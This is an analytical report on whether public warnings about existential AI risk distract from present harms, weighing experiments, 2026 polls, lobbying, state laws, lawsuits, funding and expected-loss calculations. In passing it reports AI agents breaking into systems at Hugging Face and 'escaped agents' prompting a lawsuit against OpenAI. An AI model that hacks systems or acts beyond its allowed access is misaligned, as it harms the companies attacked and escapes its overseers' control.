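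None of this shows that the warnings helped, because ChatGPT had made people curious about almost everything to do with AI. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that ChatGPT could explain both the surge of investment in AI and the growing concern about existential risk. After adjustment for general interest in AI, the links between searches are weak, and some are positive and others negative. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI. These estimates also assume that no other event affected both kinds of search. Some of the new Twitter followers may have come only to watch the argument.

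Funding and policy followed a similar course. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But foundations plan their grants months ahead, so the August grant is weak evidence about the effect of a statement published at the end of May. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

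Environmentalists have faced a similar choice for decades, since air pollution kills people now and climate change threatens many more later. Rich countries began to worry about the climate after they had largely brought air pollution under control, and poor countries never stopped worrying about dirty air. In richer countries, the share of deaths caused by air pollution has fallen over the past thirty years. This is weak evidence that concern about the climate didn't draw attention from air pollution, because the share might have fallen faster without that concern.

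### The headline experiments

An experiment can separate the effect of warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, because the researchers decide who sees the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 different people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so they could not choose a test that favored their hypotheses afterwards.

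Each study divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

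As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe, but only modestly, by 0.28 on a 5-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants in the third study still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also thought the two kinds of harm would have about equal impact if they happened, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction.

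The effect on concern about immediate harms is what matters for the distraction argument, and it was inconsistent.

| How participants rated immediate harms after existential headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | Up 0.18 of 5 points | – | Up 0.12 of 5 points, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years | – | Up 0.36 of 10 points, not significant | Up 0.07 of 10 points, not significant |
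| Impact if they happened | – | Down 0.42 of 10 points, borderline | Up 0.11 of 10 points, not significant |

"Significant" here means significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and even if headlines had no effect on anything, three or four tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Researchers therefore adjust their P values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least as large. After adjustment, the rise in Study 1 was clearly significant, but the fall in Study 2 narrowly missed the threshold, with a P value of 0.051.

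A p-value of 0.051 does not prove that there was no effect. The fall in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction in any of the three experiments, and relative to the length of the scale it is about as large as the rise in Study 1. However, the fall did not recur in Study 3, which repeated the question with more people. The published figures imply that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect could still exist, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

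The rise in Study 1 is not solid evidence that worry spreads, either. Hoes and Gilardi realised that their question about capacity mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they separated the two in later studies. When they asked about capacity again in Study 3, the rise was smaller and no longer significant.

So the title of their article is slightly overstated. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

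The experiments also leave out most of what critics complain about. Participants saw one set of headlines and answered at once, so the results don't show what months of such headlines would do. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that prints a warning about extinction usually leaves out something else, a choice editors make before anyone reads the paper. The article tests the distraction argument only on participants' ratings. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI development, but they did not observe editors or legislators. The fieldwork took place in 2024, when an AI agent breaking into a company was still hypothetical for most people.

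Some critics have changed their minds, including Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the sceptical newsletter AI Snake Oil. He praised the article and admitted that he had been wrong to think warnings about AI distract from present harms, though he had reached that view more than a year earlier. He thinks the warnings have distracted neither individuals nor the groups that lobby over policy. Freire and colleagues, who reviewed the research in September 2026, accept that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but consider the wider question contested. They cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

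To test whether warnings about AI draw attention from present harms, researchers would have to compare what newspapers and official documents cover before and after a wave of warnings. Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins's study of British headlines as evidence that alarming coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. That finding doesn't show which stories, if any, the alarming ones replaced.

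A Harvard talk about existential risk provides the closest thing to a later test of the warnings themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, with a smaller shift among people who already knew the subject. A talk can clearly change minds more than five headlines can. But people who choose to attend such a talk, and whose median estimate is already 50%, aren't typical of the public, and a higher estimate of extinction risk doesn't show whether they came to care less about other problems.

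### Polls after the Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 exposed far more people to the warning than any experiment could. A few days later, the polling firm Public First interviewed 2,064 Americans for Politico. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Across the survey's six countries, an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain, according to the Ukrainian outlet IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

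These numbers are high, but without an earlier round of the same poll they don't show how much of the fear was new. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. Two Ipsos polls about jobs, for example, are hard to compare because they asked different questions. In August 2025, 71% of Americans said they worried about AI putting too many people permanently out of work, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. In October 2026, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The distraction argument predicts that concern about jobs would fall during a year of growing alarm, but the six-point difference may not reflect such a fall, because people can worry about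 a risk they consider moderate.

Most polls that asked the same question more than once found concern about jobs rising before September. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points in a year, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026). Pew's figure rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% this year, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers now fear technology will make their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year ago. Gallup published that result only a week after Coxon's post, so the post probably had little effect on it.

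Polls by CBS News and YouGov come closest to a before-and-after comparison. In the CBS News poll of May 2026, a majority expected AI to take away American jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, at the height of the alarm about machines acting alone, still describes wide concern about jobs. It also found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, and that even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

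The October poll offers another way to test whether fear of extinction reduces other fears. If it does, the groups most afraid of extinction should be less concerned about other risks. The table shows the percentage in each group who saw a high risk.

| High risk from AI | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 63% | 55% |
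| Economic inequality grows | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 40% | 34% | 24% |

People who fear one harm from AI tend to fear others too. CBS found the same pattern in September, when people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This fits the idea that worry about one harm spreads to others, but people who distrust technology companies might simply give pessimistic answers to every question. Party politics also plays some part. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A simple limit on how much people can worry would probably affect both groups.

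British polls suggest that the public can worry about both catastrophe and economic harm from AI. In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In May 2026, seven in ten were worried about its economic effects, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

The best test would have been to survey the same people before and after 8 September, as Evensen and colleagues did with Covid. The existing polls are consistent with no distraction, or with a small distraction masked by a general rise in worry. They are evidence against the idea that the public stopped caring about jobs or misuse once researchers began to talk about extinction.

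The top fear in the October poll was that AI would hack secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk. AI agents had hacked such systems at Hugging Face in July, so it is hard to tell whether these respondents were worried about a present harm or about loss of control.

### Worry that takes up little attention

A weakness of surveys that let people rate each danger separately is that respondents don't have to choose between them. In an October AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A legislator with limited time for AI would have to choose which to work on.

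Polls that ask people to rank their concerns come closer to measuring attention, and AI ranks low in them. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that just before the November midterm elections, the economy and living costs were still well ahead of AI among voters' concerns. If a larger subject is drawing attention away from biased algorithms, it is more likely to be the cost of living than superintelligence.

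In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters that finished in early June. The survey found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of the sample expected extinction but did not name AI, only about 2% did both, and roughly 4% named AI without expecting extinction. Before the September alarm, then, about two-thirds of the few voters who named AI as a top issue were presumably concerned about something other than extinction.

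## Whether warnings about AI serve companies and shape law and funding

Critics who call warnings about losing control of AI a distraction often mean that they distract legislators, rather than the public. They suspect that AI companies gain from alarm about the future, because officials busy with superintelligence have less time for biased hiring software or chatbots that harm children. This suspicion is easier to check than claims about what worries the public, since laws, lawsuits and campaign donations leave records.

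### The distraction argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues gathered versions of the argument from the 2023 *Nature* editorial, a philosopher's blog and press interviews, and put them into one form:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves.
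   - AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their bills on what AI might do later.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

For each effect that critics attribute to talk of existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. The critics' argument requires all three answers to be yes. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023, but some of that money could pay for fixing current problems. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which may do nothing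 to restrain a superintelligence.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. His affiliation is a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong. Much of the evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024, before the companies began asking for a slowdown.

### The critics' case in autumn 2026

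In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published six days after Jacob Coxon's post, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for companies that would rather not address the harm they already do. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI was being newly banned in classrooms. She added that the people who profit from AI would probably also profit from spending on AI safety.

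The science writer Philip Ball published a milder version on the same day, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). He believes that Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke in good faith, but he cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who thinks such claims can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball wants urgent laws on fraud, deepfakes, copyright and AI-generated images of child abuse. In October he argued in *Prospect* that the industry had set the terms of the whole debate, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how news coverage establishes who counts as an expert.

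Neither writer needs to show that the executives are lying, and Lennard says their beliefs don't matter to her case. The executives' motives also don't settle whether the danger is real. A locksmith who warns of burglaries makes money from the fear, but the burglaries may still be happening, and police records would show whether they are. Motive matters more when outsiders can't check the claim, as with models that a company has not released. Ball is right that journalists should have asked Hubinger how he arrived at his 10%.

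The suspicion about timing is weaker. The September alarm began with an employee who had resigned, and it followed a real break-in. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on a conservative website, suggests the publicity was coordinated because the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people who run groups with funding linked to an Anthropic investor. Those details suggest that someone prepared the publicity, but not that Anthropic wanted it. If anyone hoped the warnings would protect data centres, that did not happen. In November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

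### Whether alarm attracts investors

Ball suggests that warnings about AI can help sell it, because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public make this plausible. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The market estimate and the call for a slowdown both depend on the expectation that AI will become extraordinarily capable.

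But Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell in the days after the warnings. A few days of share prices prove little, since many things move them. Townhall cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing for the share sale would list the backlash against AI as a risk to the business. The backlash is also about jobs and electricity bills, but fear of the technology probably adds to it. In a CNBC poll that autumn, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause work on advanced AI until Congress passed rules. Investors would lose money if voters got that pause, even if they find a dangerous product exciting.

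### Executives in Washington

On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to "self-police", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios column. Executives had spent the month warning of disaster, and the result was a promise to supervise themselves, which is almost exactly what the distraction argument predicts. By early December there was still no new federal law.

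The warnings are not the only possible cause, however. In December 2025, President Trump had ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", so his administration already preferred light regulation. Without the warnings, there might have been no agreement. The attention also didn't make the executives popular. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with them and now saw them as a political liability.

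The industry's election money also went to opposing sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* listed Leading the Future's funds as $125 million and Public First Action's as $80 million, half of which came from Anthropic.

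Leading the Future had spent about $34 million on candidates by 20 October, and groups that favour stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. In the largest contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

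Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and took this as a sign that the networks knew how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Executives are prominent, but they have not dominated the results. Their advertisements did not steer voters towards superintelligence either. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs.

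### What companies ask for and what they resist

Amodei set out his most detailed proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause but outlines a federal law with five parts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
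- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

None of the five proposals deals specifically with fraud, discrimination or children, which supports the complaint that companies prefer to talk about the future. But they are not proposals to leave companies unregulated.

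OpenAI's position is less clear. On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Yet Brockman and his wife are among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, which had just spent millions opposing the co-author of a state safety law. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI. That view is coherent, but until Congress passes a law, opposing state laws means leaving AI without one.

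Companies and business groups have taken different sides on both kinds of law.

| Bill | Concern | Main content | Companies and business groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI later said it could "live with it" |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Similar to SB 53 | Leading the Future attacked its co-author |
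| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Catastrophic risk | Adds yearly independent audits from 2028 | OpenAI endorsed it after opposing similar bills |
| California AB 1064 (2025, vetoed) | Children and chatbots | A ban on minors using chatbots capable of promoting self-harm or sexual talk | The technology industry opposed it |
| California SB 1119 (2026) | Children and chatbots | Risk assessments, audits and warnings to parents | OpenAI supported it |
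| California SB 947 (2026) | Automated decisions at work | Employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire people | The state chamber of commerce opposed it |

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports OpenAI's change of position in Illinois, and the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports its support for SB 1119. If companies were using warnings about future harms to avoid rules on present ones, they would support the first three bills and fight the last three. Six bills are too few for a firm conclusion, but what a bill requires seems to predict companies' responses better than whether the harm is present or future. They accept duties to assess and report more readily than bans.

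They also resist liability. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, warns that broad liability could harm innovation, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. It argues from costs, legal uncertainty and America's lead in AI, and does not invoke superintelligence. Governor Gavin Newsom's reason for vetoing AB 1064 was equally ordinary. He feared that its broad restrictions might keep minors from using chatbots at all, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom vetoes AI child protection bill amid tech industry opposition* (2025). Companies that want to stop a law on present harms can lobby against it directly, which is simpler than raising public fear of extinction.

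### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which oversaw American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. In October 2025, after Anthropic had supported SB 53, Trump's technology adviser David Sacks accused the company of wanting the same protection and called its strategy "fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

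He argues that the fixed costs of Amodei's latest proposals would fall hardest on small developers. If assessments and audits cost a developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to the most powerful models. But according to the Axios column, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting every small developer would therefore leave some dangerous models uncovered.

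The 90-day wait before using a new model to build the next one could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on which companies had to wait. Townhall estimates that Meta's open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If only the leading companies had to wait, their rivals could close much of that gap, but if every company had to wait, the leaders would keep their lead.

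In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they were frightened, since they set the pace. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he argues that customers and the threat of lawsuits already push companies towards reliable models. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei answers that only a law can bind every company, which is a good reason to want a law but doesn't justify letting Anthropic write it.

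A better sign of capture would be an attempt to replace liability with audits. A large company pays roughly the same for audits however much damage its products do, but its liability grows with the damage. Amodei's September essay never mentioned product liability, as Townhall noticed. His November essay does, which removes the most suspicious omission, at least on paper. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Amodei says that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from being sued.

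The independence of evaluators remains a problem. Sacks says that METR, an obvious candidate, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Mowshowitz wants stricter rules than Amodei does, but he also asks who would audit the companies' risk reports, and he thinks companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei is sincere, but objects to letting the industry police itself when Anthropic is winning the race. Sacks, a venture capitalist, has interests of his own, but all three have found much the same weakness despite their very different politics. California has begun to address it with a law, supported by Anthropic, that requires the state to make rules for independent evaluators.

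### Counting the laws

MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 AI laws that American states enacted that year. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes, and only two, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were broad safety laws for advanced models. The pattern continued in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was about to adopt a full law on advanced models.

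Researchers disagree about what counts as an AI law. Brennen's centre at New York University counted 159 for 2025. For the first half of 2026, Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) gives a lower total than Brennen's. But both describe chatbots as a leading concern and laws on advanced models as rare.

The number of laws does not show how important they are. The Transparency Coalition describes one measure affirming that public school teachers must be human, and it adds as much to a total as the Illinois audits do. Still, legislators wrote 67 laws on deepfakes and two on catastrophic risk in one year, so they have not stopped addressing present problems.

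Protections against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, did weaken. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad laws against it. Colorado passed such a law in 2024 and later replaced it with a narrower one on important automated decisions. This is the strongest example for the view that fear of the future has crowded out older concerns.

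The people who weakened the law, however, were worried about its effect on innovation. Colorado's governor already had this concern when he signed the original, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Trump's order then pressed states to drop demanding AI laws but indicated that they could keep rules on child safety and data centres, and states went on to pass many laws on both. The administration has also opposed state laws on advanced models, so the same pressure held back work on both discrimination and catastrophic risk.

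### What California did each year

California has not consistently favoured laws on catastrophic AI risk over laws on other AI harms, or the reverse. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and about two weeks later vetoed AB 1064, on children's safety. Those two decisions look like a trade of one protection for the other, but that autumn he also signed laws on deepfake pornography and on chatbot users who show signs of suicidal thinking, along with AB 316, which stops companies from blaming their AI in court.

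Coxon posted his warning on September 8, 2026. On September 9, Newsom signed the AI oversight laws that Anthropic supported, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). On September 10, he signed 13 bills to protect children from technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). They include SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

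By the end of the month, Newsom had signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). SB 947, on automated firing, was among the last he signed. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that employers must now tell workers in writing if mass layoffs are due to AI.

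Legislators had finished work on all these bills by 31 August, before the alarm began. The signatures therefore show that a governor stayed interested in present harms during the most frightening month of the debate, but they can't show what legislators will choose to work on next year.

### Lawsuits

Lawsuits are harder to count by topic, but those over present harms began earlier. San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 deepfake pornography websites in 2024, and 10 have since shut down. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The largest sum comes from a social media case that Meta settled in August 2026, in which California and 28 other states claimed it had designed its platforms to addict children. Jefferson Public Radio puts the settlement at $17 billion, while Education Week reports up to $18 billion.

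Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, helped lead the states' case against Meta. Three months after that settlement, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office has a limited number of lawyers, so each case takes some of their time from the others. But his suit over escaped agents did not replace the Meta suit over children. The OpenAI suit also cites many of the same failings that a case about present harms would, such as careless testing and misleading statements about safety.

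### Funding

The evidence on funding is much thinner. A 2026 Townhall column states that Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire and early investor in Anthropic, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, but it gives no period for this sum and doesn't separate research from campaigning. On the other side, the best-documented figure is the Ford Foundation's $1.33 million grant to the Algorithmic Justice League in 2023. One donor's total and a single grant can't show how much the two fields receive.

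Work on AI safety seems to have richer donors. Their money pays for researchers, conferences and offices in Washington, so it influences which problems officials hear about. Ball's complaint about who counts as an expert may have more to do with this funding than with anything Coxon wrote. The funding also gives a few donors with shares in AI companies considerable influence over the people who are supposed to criticise those companies.

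Unequal funding is different from diversion. Moskovitz's money was diverted only if he would otherwise have given it to groups working on biased algorithms, but he might have spent it on medicine or kept it. The Ford grant was much larger than the foundation's previous one, so in that small case funding for work on present harms grew while fear of extinction also grew.

### The bargain over state laws

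Congress could create a real trade-off. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft bill that would create national rules for advanced models and, in return, override certain state laws on AI development for three years. The draft leaves most state laws on present harms alone, but a final version might not. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Leading the Future's non-profit arm has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override state AI laws.

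Anthropic has considered a bargain too. In September it gave a few congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws on AI safety, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the company's defence that any override should be narrow and that its draft let states keep their laws on child protection and liability. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas.

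Other people who fear superintelligence may be willing to give up more. Mowshowitz insists that Congress must not stop states from regulating the most advanced models, but he is open to it overriding state laws on content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, the subjects on which states have been most active. If enough AI safety advocates took that view, Congress could override a law like Adam's as part of a deal to pass a federal law on superintelligence.

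## How to set priorities when the risk is disputed

Trading state laws on child safety for a federal law on superintelligence means weighing harms that are certain against a catastrophe that may never happen. Economists and insurers usually begin with expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10, so by this measure it is worth paying up to $10 to remove the risk.

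### A certain harm and a possible catastrophe

Suppose AI systems seriously harm a million people every year, for instance through wrongful benefit decisions and fraud, and each year there is also some chance of a catastrophe that harms all eight billion people alive. If every person harmed counts equally, which of the two has the greater expected harm depends entirely on the chance of catastrophe.

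| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected number of people harmed | Compared with the certain million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 80 times larger |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | A fifth smaller |
| One in a billion | 8 | 125,000 times smaller |

The ranking reverses at an annual risk of 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. The median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.05% a year, four times that threshold.

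Counting everyone equally is unrealistic, because losing a benefit payment is much less bad than dying. If each death counts as much as 100 of the present harms, the ranking flips at one chance in 800,000 instead. Including future generations would lower that threshold much further. People can reach almost any ranking by choosing a probability and a weight, so the calculation is most useful for finding out which of those choices they disagree about.

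### What the next dollar would do

Even a correct ranking would not be enough to decide where to spend money, because a large risk may be impossible to reduce and a small one easy. Suppose a foundation has $10 million, enough to pay for checks on benefit systems that would spare 10,000 people from harm. If everyone again counts equally, the foundation would do as much good by spending the money on preventing the catastrophe only if that lowered the probability by 1.25 in a million.

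If the risk is 1%, the foundation only has to reduce it by one part in 8,000 to compete with the benefit checks. If the risk is 0.01%, it has to reduce it by one part in 80. If the risk is one in a billion, eliminating it would spare eight people on average, so no project could compete.

Someone who thinks the catastrophe is the bigger problem could therefore still fund the checks if nobody knows how to make the catastrophe even slightly less likely. Extra money also tends to achieve less as a field grows, because the first grants usually go to the most promising work. That is a good reason to fund work on both problems even if one is clearly larger.

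The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds effectiveness into the calculation. He multiplies three numbers:

- American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, which is 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- He takes the risk of extinction over the next two decades to be 1%.
- He assumes that spending 1% more on prevention would cut that risk by 0.01% of its size.

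Multiplying 180, 1% and 0.01 gives 1.8%, roughly the share of national income worth spending each year. The calculation does not include any value for future generations. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of their national income during Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

In his full model, the recommended spending averages over 8% across many combinations of assumptions. But it can also be zero, when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. With his standard assumptions about everything else, it drops to zero once the risk over the next decade falls below about 0.25%.

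One percent of American national income is about $300 billion a year. Loi and colleagues, who think work on distant risks already gets too much money, cite $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. That is much more than the grants for work on biased algorithms, but a tiny fraction of the sum Jones has in mind. However, his figure for how effective the spending would be is a guess, and nobody has shown that researchers could use hundreds of billions of dollars to lower the risk.

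*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even larger figure, calculating that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun believes. This is the value of guaranteed safety. A research grant buys only a chance of making people safer, so it is worth much less.

### A low bar for attention

Price and Connelly had criticised *Nature*'s editorial on the grounds that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) puts a rough number on this rule. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could wipe out humanity.

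The rule also affects how much evidence each side needs. Emergency departments treat many patients whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because sending home one person with a heart attack would be much worse. Price argues that people who want to set aside the danger from AI likewise need far stronger evidence than people who want it taken seriously. A sceptic who is 99% sure that AI will never cause extinction still gives it a 1% chance of doing so, which is 100,000 times Price's limit.

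The bar can be this low because paying attention to a danger takes few resources. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths, and under Jones's model the right amount to spend on a risk that small is zero. A danger that passes Price's test deserves a proper investigation, but it deserves a large share of the budget only if it passes a much harder test.

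### Objections to acting on small probabilities

If every probability above zero counts, people can win any argument about priorities by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises to repay the victim tomorrow with more than he takes. The victim thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so the mugger keeps raising the promised sum until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

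Price admits that his rule could prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster were big enough. He replies that people should rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer for someone who estimates the risk at 1%, but it doesn't help someone who estimates it at one in a billion, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk.

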